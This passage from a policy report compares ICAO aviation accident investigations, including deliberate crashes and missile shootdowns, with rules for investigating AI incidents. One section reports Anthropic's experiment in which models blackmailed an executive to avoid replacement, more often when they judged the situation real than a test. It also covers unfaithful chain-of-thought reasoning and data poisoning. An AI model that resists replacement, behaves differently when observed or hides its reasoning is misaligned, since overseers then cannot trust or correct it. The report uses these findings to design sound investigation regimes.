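Prosecutors can also obstruct investigators by holding the wreckage or recordings. The annex gives investigators unrestricted access to evidence without delay, but it only recommends that states arrange cooperation with the courts. In October 2020, ICAO's audits showed that only about 42% of states had effective means of keeping safety and judicial investigations separate and stopping one from impeding the other. The amendment ICAO adopted in March 2026 clarifies the right of access, because some authorities had misread the existing text as permitting restrictions. ICAO also acknowledged that some states had ended safety investigations or handed them over entirely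 to other organisations. This concern arose from recent crashes in which investigators suspected a deliberate act.

The published report is another weak point in the separation between finding causes and assigning blame. ICAO's model law would bar courts from using it as evidence of blame and would excuse investigators from testifying. Under the annex itself, states are only asked to consider such protections, or a compromise in which courts may use the report's facts but not its analysis. Even a complete ban would have limited effect, since a lawyer can read the report and hire experts to prove the same points.

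### Whether companies should have a safe harbour for AI incidents

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people or companies from some legal consequences if they meet conditions such as reporting an incident promptly and honestly. A weak version would specify only that a report is not an admission of fault, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already does. A stronger one would stop courts from using the report as evidence, and the strongest would give immunity for the incident itself.

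The argument for some protection is that regulators depend heavily on companies for information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that models may show unexpected abilities after release and cause kinds of incident nobody anticipated. Outsiders may not notice the problem, and the developer's staff may be the only people who can explain it.

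*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents and backs its deadlines with fines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that this reporting should be separated from liability. On this view, a report should help prevent further incidents without being used as evidence against the company over the incident it describes.

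*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that companies may under-report because they fear exposing their intellectual property. It suggests that Article 73 could borrow from the EU's aviation reporting rules, which combine a duty to report with just culture and the removal of identifying details. Removing those details would be harder in AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models and even a short description of an incident might reveal which one was responsible. The paper also suggests releasing different amounts of detail to the public, researchers and courts. This would help, but the authority receiving the report would still know who sent it.

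That authority currently has more than one job. In its draft guidelines on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) says one aim of reporting is to make providers take responsibility for their products, and it expects the authorities to take corrective measures. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes this aim as accountability. Denmark also sends aviation reports to the regulator, but its law bars prosecutions based on them. For AI, the EU requires providers to report and penalises those who don't, but it gives no equivalent protection to those who do.

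Critics of a safe harbour can reply that an AI company, unlike a frightened controller, may have decided to release a risky product because doing so was profitable, and that immunity would reduce the penalty for that decision. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) accepts the principle that "blame is the enemy of safety", but notes that Boeing's culture produced irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs despite the wider industry's emphasis on safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from aviation to the one Chatzipanagiotis draws, and argues that AI needs strong liability rules that make clear which people are accountable.

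Companies may also change their behavior in response to reporting rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a scheme in which the number of reportable incidents depends partly on the safety claims a company has made. The paper concedes that this would encourage companies to claim as little as possible about safety.

Aviation partly avoids this conflict because it gives its strongest protection to individuals. A Danish controller's immunity, for example, does not extend to the airline. The closest AI equivalent would protect an engineer who reports a fault and limit how their statement could be used, while leaving the company liable for the harm. But Article 73 requires the provider to report, so the organisation making the report is also the likely defendant, and it would still have a reason to say little even if its employees were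 protected.

American companies face similar pressure. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The following month California sued OpenAI over a break-in that its AI agents had carried out during a security test, according to the Los Angeles Times. The public has a legitimate interest in both actions. But without a separate safety investigation, a company's internal review may be the fullest account of what went wrong, and its lawyers have reason to worry about any candid statement in it. A rule like Annex 13's would protect what employees tell safety investigators and leave the original logs available to courts.

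A safe harbour would be easiest to introduce for near-misses. Denmark gives immunity only where no accident has occurred, while Article 73 covers incidents that have already caused harm, so copying the Danish rule would protect few of the reports that the EU now requires. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a debate over whether companies should also have to report near-misses. If legislators add that duty, they could offer generous protection without taking compensation away from anyone. Blanket immunity is much harder to justify once an AI system has injured people, and a case-by-case balancing test would be a better model there.

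## What happens when a crash may have been deliberate?

Just culture does not protect someone who means to do harm, but investigators often can't tell at first whether anyone meant to. A steep dive may come from a jammed control, a confused pilot or a pilot who wants to die. Annex 13 therefore has to work before anyone knows whether a crash was an accident or a crime. The suspect was a pilot in the four cases below, but may be a government in a missile attack.

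### When security authorities become involved

*Unlawful interference* is aviation's term for acts such as hijacking, sabotage or attack that endanger civil aviation. If investigators know or suspect such an act was involved, paragraph 5.11 requires the investigator-in-charge to immediately ensure that the security authorities of the states concerned are informed. Investigators need not be "absolutely sure", according to ICAO's training slides, and the act need not have caused the crash. The duty would still apply, for example, if a passenger had smuggled a weapon onto an aircraft that then lost an engine.

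The paragraph does not require the safety investigators to stop. A deliberate crash that destroys the aircraft is still an "accident" under ICAO's definition. A government might argue otherwise because the definition leaves out injuries that are self-inflicted or inflicted by other people, but that exclusion covers only injuries. The amendment of March 2026 clarifies that states must complete investigations into such crashes.

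National law determines which inquiry has priority. The U.S. Code normally puts the NTSB's investigation ahead of any other federal agency's. But if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds that circumstances "reasonably indicate" a possible intentional criminal act, the NTSB must give priority to the FBI. This is a low threshold, since the act need only be possible. The FBI then goes first at the site and with the evidence, but the U.S. Code (2011) lets the NTSB continue its own safety investigation.

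### SilkAir 185: no agreed cause

On 19 December 1997, a SilkAir Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore dived from 35,000 feet into the Musi River in Sumatra, killing all 104 people on board. Indonesia led the investigation as the State of Occurrence. The aircraft was registered in Singapore, operated by a Singaporean airline, and designed and built in the United States.

Both flight recorders stopped before the dive, the cockpit voice recorder first and the data recorder about six minutes later. Investigators therefore had to work from radar positions, wreckage and what they could learn about the crew. The wreckage showed that the tail's trim, which holds the nose up or down, was at its nose-down limit. They also learned that the captain had lost money trading shares.

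Indonesia's final report, published in December 2000, concluded that the technical investigation had found no evidence to explain the crash. The NTSB disagreed in comments attached to the report. It argued that no mechanical failure had contributed, that someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose, and that the pilots could have recovered from the dive but nobody tried. It considered the captain more likely than the first officer to have pushed the nose down. Police in Singapore had looked for a motive among the crew and passengers and found no evidence of one.

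The courts did not settle the matter either. In 2001 a Singapore judge ruled that families suing the airline had not proved the crash was intentional. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury blamed a defective rudder valve and ordered its manufacturer to pay three families about $44 million. The jury did not have the NTSB's conclusions, because American law keeps them out of damages trials.

The American account fits the evidence best, though Boeing also had reason to prefer it. The NTSB had been willing to fault the 737 before, and in 1999 it blamed the plane's rudder valve for an earlier crash in Pennsylvania. Still, its case against the captain rested largely on ruling out other explanations, and because both recorders had stopped, a state that preferred to leave the question open could do so.

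### EgyptAir 990: a delegated inquiry that Egypt rejected

EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 from New York to Cairo, crashed in international waters off Massachusetts on 31 October 1999, killing 217 people. Egypt, as the State of Registry, had the right to lead the investigation but delegated it to the United States.

This time both recorders captured the start of the dive. The relief first officer was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected, the engines went to idle and the nose dropped. He repeated a phrase translated as "I rely on God". The captain came back, asked what was happening and told him to pull. The two halves of the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, then moved in opposite directions, as they would if one pilot were pulling and the other pushing. Someone also cut off the fuel to both engines.

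Within about two weeks, the NTSB was preparing to hand leadership of the investigation to the FBI, but Egypt objected and the NTSB kept it. Egyptian officials said the Americans had misunderstood an ordinary religious expression, and that nothing in the officer's life suggested suicide. Egypt's civil aviation authority argued that a mechanical fault in the right elevator could have caused the dive.

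The NTSB tested possible elevator failures and found that none matched the recorded flight, and that the crew could have recovered from them. Its 2002 report gave the probable cause as the aircraft's departure from cruising flight as a result of the relief first officer's control inputs, and said the reason for his actions "was not determined". The report never called the crash suicide or murder. This careful wording kept the finding within what the recorders could support, but Egypt continued to reject the conclusion that its pilot had caused the crash.

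Egypt's decision to delegate the investigation to the United States gave the inquiry a strong laboratory and led to a published report. But the country that built the aircraft then cleared the aircraft and blamed an Egyptian citizen. Egypt could object to that finding in a way it could not have objected to its own report.

### Germanwings 9525: the prosecutor spoke first

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's BEA led the safety investigation, while a prosecutor in Marseille opened a criminal one.

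Two days after the crash, the prosecutor, Brice Robin, announced that the co-pilot had locked the captain out and deliberately flown the aircraft into the ground. He relied on the cockpit voice recording. Searchers did not find the flight data recorder until 2 April. Pilots' groups criticised the leaks and the speed of the announcement. They had reason to, because a sound recording can mislead without data on what the aircraft was doing. In this case, the data confirmed Robin's account. The early announcement also had a safety benefit. On 27 March, the European regulator recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times.

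The BEA went beyond Robin's account and investigated how a man so ill had come to be flying. In its final report, published in March 2016, it agreed that the co-pilot had planned the crash, and found that he had briefly practised setting a very low altitude on the previous flight that day. It also found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but nobody had told the airline. The co-pilot feared losing his licence and his income, and German rules did not make clear when a doctor could break confidentiality to protect the public.

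The BEA made 11 recommendations, including closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, support from fellow pilots, and ways to reduce the financial cost of losing a licence. In 2018 the EU required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before hiring them and to give them access to a support programme. The co-pilot's father publicly disputed the findings in 2017, but German prosecutors accepted that his son was responsible and closed their inquiry without charging anyone else.

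No one could be convicted, because the only suspect was dead. If France had stopped at the prosecutor's finding, no official body would have investigated the weaknesses in medical supervision.

### China Eastern 5735: data without a final report

China Eastern Flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800, was flying from Kunming to Guangzhou on 21 March 2022 when it dived into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. China was the state of occurrence, registry and operator. The United States took part because American companies had built the aircraft and engines, and the flight recorders went to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington.

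The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), which is leading the investigation, published a preliminary report within 30 days. It found nothing wrong with the crew's licences or health checks, the aircraft or the weather. In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials suspected someone in the cockpit of crashing the plane deliberately. The CAAC has denied that the crash was intentional. It last gave a public update in March 2024.

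Most of what outsiders know comes from the NTSB's record of the flight data, released in spring 2026. The fuel switches for both engines moved to cutoff at 29,000 feet, and nobody moved them back (Regan, *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*). A pilot has to lift each switch before it will move. Former NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the aircraft then dived and rolled through at least one full turn. In an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal, he said the control wheel's back-and-forth movement had "the earmarks of a struggle" but was not conclusive.

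There is strong evidence that the act was deliberate but only weak evidence against any particular person. The flight data do not show who moved the switches, and the flight data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet. The voice recorder kept running on a battery. NTSB specialists recovered four recordings from it and sent them to the CAAC, but the NTSB did not keep a copy. American law would in any case have barred the NTSB from releasing the recordings, though not a transcript, according to its *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*. Only China therefore has the evidence most likely to show who was at the controls.

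The data became public because the United States had filed a difference from Annex 13's rule that the lead state must consent to any release. American law requires the NTSB to release its records of a foreign investigation once the final report appears or two years have passed since the crash, whichever comes first. Emails in the NTSB's *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA* show that NTSB investigator Sathya Silva warned the CAAC of this in March 2024, the day before the two years ran out. Silva wrote that the NTSB would rather the CAAC publish the data in a final report. The CAAC's Lin Hang thanked the Americans for their support and asked for a meeting. No report followed, and in January 2026 a Chinese citizen requested the files under the US Freedom of Information Act.

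In this case, states' freedom to depart from the annex, which usually looks like a weakness, gave the public evidence that the annex would have kept confidential indefinitely. That freedom could also make a government hesitate to send its recorders to Washington.

China did not publish the required anniversary statements in 2025 or 2026. AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* (June 2025) covered a document circulating on Chinese social media that may explain why. The document, presented as the CAAC's reply to an information request, said that publication might endanger national security and social stability. Journalists had not managed to authenticate it by May 2026.

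### What decided the outcome

Good evidence helped but did not guarantee a report. Investigators knew far more about the start of China Eastern's dive than about SilkAir's, yet Indonesia published a final report on SilkAir within three years, and China has not published one on China Eastern after more than four. The clearest difference is that China was investigating its own citizens and a state-owned airline. In the other three cases, the lead investigator came from a different country than the suspected pilot. Lin's accident investigation division is also part of the CAAC, China's aviation regulator, despite the annex's rule on independence.

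An outside investigator made publication of the findings more likely but could not make the accused pilot's government accept them. Egypt rejected the finding against its pilot, while Germany accepted the one against the Germanwings co-pilot. The Germanwings case can't show whether the trust between French and German institutions or the unusually complete evidence mattered more. Four famous crashes are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a state should not investigate alone when its own people are the suspects.

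### Intent in an AI incident

AI investigators would have more explanations to consider. Suppose an AI agent that helps run an electricity network switches off several substations, causing blackouts in two countries. A person may have misused the agent by telling it to do so. An insider or a foreign intelligence service may have sabotaged the model. A faulty update may have fed it false readings. Or the system may have been pursuing an aim its makers did not intend, such as improving its reliability score by disconnecting the customers most likely to complain. In all four cases the logs might contain the same valid command, much as the China Eastern data show that the switches moved but not who moved them or why.

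An AI failure caused by someone breaking the rules can look much like one caused by a fault. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had broken its rules by making an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed a code update that had made it echo extremist posts by users. Outsiders had little besides the company's word for either explanation.

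Aviation has no close counterpart to an AI system pursuing an unintended aim. An aircraft's software can malfunction, but investigators don't have to ask what it was trying to achieve. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models control of email accounts at fictional companies. Some models blackmailed an executive who was about to have them replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real, but in under 7% of runs where it said it was being tested. The scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Still, the gap is a problem for investigators, because an AI system might behave well in a reconstruction if it recognises that it is in one. The NTSB could test elevator failures in a simulator without this difficulty.

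Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is useful evidence, but it can leave out what influenced the model. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers slipped hints to the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Investigators would therefore have to compare what a model wrote with what it did, as the NTSB compared the EgyptAir officer's words with the movements of the controls.

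The explanations can also overlap. An attacker might corrupt a model's training data so that it later pursues a harmful aim, making the sabotage and the unintended aim parts of the same cause. Or a criminal might misuse a system whose developer had ignored a known weakness in its safeguards. As with Germanwings, identifying the culprit would not explain why nobody had stopped them.

If the choice of investigator depended on the suspected cause, each party would have a reason to push its own theory in the first hours, when there was the least evidence. A developer would prefer the cause to be a customer's misuse of its model, the customer would prefer a defect in the model, and a government accused of sabotage would prefer a fault. A government could also call an incident sabotage and move the investigation into a secret inquiry.

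Annex 13 offers a better starting point, because the State of Occurrence leads the investigation whether the cause is a broken part or a pilot's deliberate act. An AI rule could work in the same way. Investigators who suspected a hostile act would have to alert the police or security services, who could open their own inquiry and share the evidence, while the safety investigation continued to a published report. Continuing the safety investigation matters most when the AI system itself formed the harmful aim, because a court cannot convict a model, and prosecutors who found no crime by its makers would have no reason to keep asking how training produced the aim. Safety investigators would still have a reason to ask, and they could establish what the system did without first settling whether it "meant" to do it, as the NTSB did in the EgyptAir case.

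## What happens when the suspect is a state?

Keeping the same investigator whatever the cause works less well when the suspected cause is a missile. Under paragraph 5.1 of Annex 13, the State of Occurrence leads the investigation even if its own forces shot the aircraft down. The annex makes no exception for conflicts of interest. Other states can take over under paragraph 5.1.3 only if the State of Occurrence does not investigate at all, so a government that opens an inquiry and runs it badly keeps control.

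Investigators must be independent of any body that could interfere, which would include an army. This rule is of limited help, because a small civilian office still has to ask its own country's armed forces for radar recordings, launch logs and the names of the crew on duty, and the forces can refuse on grounds of national security.

Governments have known about the problem since at least 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 with 269 people on board. ICAO did not add guidance on such conflicts of interest to the annex until March 2026. Of the three shootdowns below, one was investigated by a country that had lost many citizens, one by the country that fired, and one by a neighbouring country where the damaged aircraft happened to come down.

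### MH17: Ukraine hands the case to the Netherlands

On 17 July 2014, a missile hit Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine as it flew from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, killing all 298 people on board. Ukrainian forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists in the area, and each side blamed the other. As the State of Occurrence, Ukraine was responsible for the investigation. But it also owned Buk missiles, the type investigators later found had hit the plane, so an inquiry it ran would have been easy to dismiss.

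Six days after the crash, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Dutch Safety Board. About two-thirds of the dead were Dutch, but under Annex 13 those deaths alone would have entitled the Netherlands only to send an expert, not to lead the investigation. Malaysia, Ukraine, the United States, Britain, Australia and Russia appointed accredited representatives.

The Dutch had authority over the investigation, but separatists held the crash site and kept the flight recorders for several days before giving them to Malaysian officials. British specialists then read the recorders and found no sign of tampering. Fighting kept investigators away from most of the wreckage, and recovery teams began removing it only in November, after it had lain in open fields for four months.

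The board published its final report on 13 October 2015, 15 months after the crash. It concluded that the warhead of a Buk surface-to-air missile had exploded just outside the left side of the cockpit. The evidence included the pattern of damage, traces of paint, a burst of sound at the end of the cockpit recording, and steel fragments, some shaped like bow-ties, from the wreckage and the bodies of the crew. The board calculated that the missile had come from within an area of about 320 square kilometres, but did not say who had fired it.

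The board did criticise Ukraine, which had delegated the investigation to it. Three days before the crash, Ukraine had closed the airspace below 32,000 feet, and MH17 was flying at 33,000. The board found that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely, because missiles had already brought down military aircraft in the area. Yet 160 airliners crossed it on the day of the crash. A Ukrainian authority would have found it harder to write this finding, which was probably the most useful one for preventing another shootdown.

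A separate Joint Investigation Team of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine looked for the people responsible. It traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and the launch to a field that separatists controlled. In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted in their absence two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder, and acquitted a third Russian. Because the two inquiries were separate, the safety board could publish its findings seven years before the verdict. Russia also had less reason to call the board biased, because the board had admitted a Russian representative and was separate from the criminal team, of which Ukraine was a full member.

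Russia contested the findings anyway. On the day the report appeared, Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the missile, presented its own tests. The company accepted that a Buk had hit the aircraft but argued that the missile was an older version, launched from an area it said Ukraine controlled. Russia still denies responsibility, although the European Court of Human Rights and the ICAO Council found against it in separate cases in 2025.

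The technical argument had narrowed by the time the Dutch inquiry ended, though the inquiry did not persuade Russia. In the first week after the crash, Russian officials suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet might be responsible. By October 2015, the dispute was over which version of the Buk missile had hit the aircraft and where it had come from.

### PS752: Iran investigates its own military

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It then put its air defences on alert for a counter-attack but did not close its airspace. A few hours later, a missile unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired twice at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752), a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv. The crash killed all 176 people on board, including 55 Canadian citizens and many others who lived in Canada. Iranian officials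 blamed a technical fault for three days before the government admitted that its forces had shot the aircraft down.

Iran still led the investigation after the admission. Ukraine, as the State of Registry and the State of the Operator, and the United States, as the State of Design, could appoint full representatives. Canada could send only an expert, who had no right to see the draft report. The investigators worked within Iran's civil aviation regulator, but their most important witnesses belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, who answer to Iran's supreme leader rather than its ministers.

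ICAO sent advisers, and its Council applied diplomatic pressure. On 6 November 2020, ten months after the crash, the Council's 36 member states urged Iran to speed up the investigation, according to ICAO (2020). The Council's president, Salvatore Sciacchitano, said ICAO had already raised the matter with Iran's aviation authority several times. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, thanked ICAO for its efforts to speed up the investigation, particularly the read-out of the flight recorders, which Iran had not arranged until July. Iran published its final report in March 2021, four months after the Council's appeal. The pressure may have brought the report forward, but it could not control the report's contents.

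According to the report, the missile crew had not properly realigned their unit after moving it, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator mistook it for a hostile target, could not reach his commanders and fired without permission.

Iran's account covers the final minutes but leaves out most of what led to them. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that Iran had given no detailed explanation of the underlying factors and no evidence to support its version. The report did not adequately explain why the crew missed the error, why one operator was able to fire alone, or why senior officials let airliners keep taking off past missile units on high alert. It described the military's corrective measures only in general terms. An airline deciding whether to fly to Tehran in the next crisis would need those details.

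Canada also commissioned its own review, which a forensic team in Ottawa published in June 2021. The team had access to classified intelligence but not to the wreckage, the site or any Iranian witnesses. It agreed with Iran on a central point, finding no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown and concluding that the operator had probably acted alone. But it placed responsibility much higher, on the civil and military authorities whose decisions had made such a mistake likely, and called Iran's official account misleading and superficial.

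The Canadian review had weaknesses too. Canada had lost dozens of citizens, so it was hardly neutral, and outsiders cannot check findings that rest on secret intelligence. The review had no standing under Annex 13, so Iran did not have to respond to it as it would to a formal safety recommendation. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine have since taken their dispute with Iran to the ICAO Council and the International Court of Justice.

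PS752 did lead to some preventive work outside the investigation. Canada launched the Safer Skies initiative to make flying over or near conflict zones safer, and the ICAO Council endorsed it. This work could begin before Iran published anything, because the main lesson, that governments should close their airspace when they expect an attack, was already obvious.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243: a third country leads

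On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, when something outside the aircraft damaged it. The crew crossed the Caspian Sea and tried to land at Aktau, in Kazakhstan, but the aircraft crashed about 3 km from the city, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

A state less conflicted than Russia led the investigation only because the damaged aircraft reached Kazakhstan before it crashed. That made Kazakhstan the State of Occurrence, even though the damage had happened over Russia. If the pilots had crashed while trying to land at Grozny, Russia would have led an investigation into its own air defences.

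Kazakhstan's transport ministry appointed a commission the next day. Azerbaijan, Russia and Brazil, the home of the manufacturer, Embraer, sent accredited representatives to join it. Two days after the crash, ICAO said it was assigning an expert to observe the inquiry and called on the states and companies involved to protect their records. Kazakh police opened a separate criminal investigation, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (2025). As in the MH17 case, the state under suspicion had the right to see the evidence and comment on the draft report.

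The preliminary report appeared on 4 February 2025, 11 days past the 30-day limit. The cockpit voice recorder picked up two loud impacts 25 seconds apart, according to Interfax's *Kazakh Transport Ministry publishes preliminary report on AZAL plane crash inquiry* (2025). Less than two minutes after the first impact, the crew told a controller that they had hit birds. This was a reasonable guess, since the pilots could not see the outside of their aircraft, and it shows why the first explanation of a shootdown may be wrong even if nobody is lying.

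The fullest findings so far are in the interim statement that Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport issued for the first anniversary of the crash, *Промежуточное сообщение о ходе расследования авиационного происшествия с воздушным судном Embraer 190* (2025). By then, investigators had decoded both recorders and laid out parts of one hydraulic system in Aktau to see how the damage fitted together. They found that metal fragments, probably steel, could have made the holes in a hydraulic pipe. Foreign metal objects from the aircraft carried no traces of explosive. The commission concluded that elements of a warhead had presumably caused the damage, but could not establish whose warhead it was.

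Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had already said publicly on 9 October 2025 that Russian forces had fired two missiles at Ukrainian drones and that the missiles had exploded about 10 metres from the airliner, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences*. The interim statement came out eleven weeks later and did not mention this. The commission may have been reporting only what its laboratory tests could prove, since tests on a steel fragment do not show which army fired it. But Kazakhstan is also a close partner of Russia and shares a very long border with it, so it may also have had reasons to be careful about what it published, even though it was not under suspicion itself.

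Russia and Azerbaijan, the two governments most directly involved, then settled the matter between themselves. In the Azerbaijani foreign ministry's *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), issued on 15 April, they attributed the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace and said they had agreed on the consequences, including compensation. They did not say who had operated the system, why it had fired, or why Grozny's airspace was open to airliners during a drone attack.

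A Russian insurer had already paid the airline about 1 billion roubles for the aircraft, and victims and their families had received 358 million, JAMnews reported. Azerbaijan had objected that insurance payouts were not compensation from the Russian state. It had also demanded that Russia punish those responsible, but Russia's Investigative Committee closed its criminal case, and the settlement did not mention punishment.

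The settlement did not formally affect the safety investigation. When the Russian news agency TASS asked whether Kazakhstan would now end it, the transport ministry replied that the commission was still working and would publish the causes, its conclusions and its recommendations, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026). In March, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister had promised that the report would explain "step by step" when the aircraft was hit and why it crashed (Report.az's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*). Officials then expected to present the conclusions within months (The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*).

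Kazakhstan seems not to have published a final report by early December 2026, more than 23 months after the crash. If it does not publish one by 25 December, it will have to issue a second anniversary statement. Technical work explains part of the delay. At the end of 2025, the commission was still trying to recover data from a heat-damaged memory card and was negotiating with an American representative to have the card's manufacturer examine it.

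Legal changes that took effect on 13 July 2026 also transfer Kazakhstan's accident investigations to a new organisation, according to Forbes.kz's *Расследовать авиакатастрофы в Казахстане будет новая организация* (2026). *Kazakhstan Strengthens Cooperation With ICAO on Air Accident Investigations* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that ICAO has agreed to assess the new centre's capacity, identify its investigators' training needs and advise on laboratory equipment. A specialised centre should help with future crashes, though a handover in the middle of this case could slow it.

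The settlement may be a bigger obstacle than the memory card. Azerbaijan had pressed hardest for answers but now has a political reason not to reopen the argument. Other airlines still need the report, particularly the work of a group examining how Russia, Azerbaijan and the airline judged the risk of flying near a conflict. The group is using guidance that ICAO developed after MH17, so its findings could show whether the guidance works and whether anyone followed it.

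### What the choice of investigator changed

Iran, the suspect in the crash it was investigating, took 14 months to produce its report. The Dutch took 15, and Kazakhstan has taken much longer than either. The two finished reports differ more clearly in what they explained. The Dutch board criticised the government that had appointed it, including over the decision to keep the airspace open, while Iran's investigators said little about the equivalent decision by their own government.

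A neutral lead investigator also has less access to the suspect's evidence. Iran's investigators could ask the missile crew what had happened, but the Dutch could not question the crew that shot down MH17, and Kazakhstan has to rely on what Russia chooses to hand over. An outside lead can therefore establish what hit an aircraft more easily than why somebody fired. For MH17, part of the reason emerged only through police work, intercepted phone calls and a long trial.

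### What Amendment 20 changes

ICAO's Amendment 20 is meant to deal with such cases. The Council adopted it in March 2026, and it applies from November 2028. The European Commission's proposal describes two problems. Some states have dropped a safety investigation once they found unlawful interference. In other cases, the State of Occurrence may itself be linked to the act, which creates a conflict of interest. The proposal gives the downing of an aircraft as an example.

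How far each change binds a state depends on where it appears in the annex. Notes and attachments explain or supplement the standards but are not part of them. *Proposed Amendment to Annex 13* (Chakib, 2024) and the European Commission both describe the draft that ICAO sent to governments, and the table follows their descriptions.

| Change | Place in the annex | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| States must finish a safety investigation even when they find unlawful interference | Note below paragraph 5.11 | The note does not bind by itself, but it clarifies binding duties to investigate and publish |
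| Investigators have unrestricted access to all evidential material, not only "available" material | Standard 5.4.3 | Binding, unless a state files a difference |
| A state with a conflict of interest delegates to another state or a regional body | Attachment G | Guidance only |
| A state with a conflict of interest invites ICAO or other states to observe | Attachment G | Guidance only |

The duty to finish an investigation is not entirely new, because Annex 13 already required the State of Occurrence to investigate and publish a final report. It had no exception for hijackings or missiles, though some governments acted as if there were one. The note usefully removes that excuse, but a state that never publishes will still face no penalty.

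The change on evidence is small but has the most legal force. An earlier amendment had added "available" to the standard on access to evidence. Chakib, an ICAO safety officer, explains that authorities could misread the word as permission to withhold sensitive material. For example, a defence ministry could say that a classified radar recording was not "available". Deleting the word removes that argument and makes the standard consistent again with the investigator's other rights.

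Even so, the new wording mainly helps investigators within their own country. A Kazakh investigator cannot enter a Russian missile base and ask for the launch log. Kazakhstan has to rely on the separate rule that other states must supply relevant information on request, and it cannot enforce that rule if Russia says nothing relevant exists.

States may still choose whether to delegate an investigation or invite observers. The guidance also encourages them to give the public verified facts promptly and to keep victims' families informed. A government may ignore the measures aimed most directly at conflicts of interest, so ICAO went too far when it introduced the package as "new global standards" that will keep such conflicts from compromising investigations.

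One part of the draft could even reduce early disclosure. To simplify reporting to ICAO, it would remove the preliminary report from chapter 7, where it is a binding requirement. If the Council adopted that part unchanged, the 30-day report will remain only as a recommendation for accidents that attract heightened public attention. A government that had just shot down an airliner would then have more freedom to say nothing in the first month. The draft would also lower the weight above which final reports must be sent to ICAO from 5,700 kg to 2,250 kg, but the three airliners above were far heavier than both limits.

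### Whether the amendment would have helped

The amendment would have changed little about MH17, since Ukraine delegated the case without any guidance to do so. Kazakhstan was not the suspect in the crash of Flight 8243, and it had already admitted an ICAO observer. The guidance would have applied most directly to Iran, but Iran could have ignored it. The new access rule might have strengthened Iranian investigators' position against the Revolutionary Guards, but only if the investigators had been willing to use it.

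The guidance may still influence a government that is undecided. Giving up an investigation can look like an admission of guilt, but it is easier to do when ICAO recommends it for any state in that position. Other states can also cite the guidance when a suspect refuses. In 2020, the Council could urge Iran to hurry, but it had no agreed text to cite in asking why Iran was investigating its own military.

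A compulsory handover would close the gap more completely, but somebody would have to decide when it applied. If an accusation were enough, Russia could have forced Ukraine out of the MH17 investigation by blaming it for the crash. If the rule required proof, the suspect would keep control during the first weeks, when evidence is easiest to lose. A rule based on circumstances might avoid both problems. For instance, another state could take over the investigation whenever a civil aircraft crashed after flying within range of active air defences, without anyone having to decide who had fired.

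Governments drafting rules for AI incidents could write a trigger of this kind before the first emergency, when no state knows whether it will be the victim or the suspect. They would still have to persuade states to give up control in cases that involve their own military or intelligence services. In aviation, more than forty years after Flight 007, governments have agreed only to recommend that states do this.

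## Can ICAO itself act as a neutral investigator or judge?

If a state should not investigate its own armed forces, ICAO could be an alternative, because it has aviation specialists and no armed forces of its own. When governments disagree, its Council can send members of the secretariat, ICAO's permanent staff, to establish the facts. It can also rule on legal disputes between states. The Council has ordered such fact-finding only a few times since 1973, and it gave its first full ruling on a dispute in 2025.

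### Where the power to investigate comes from

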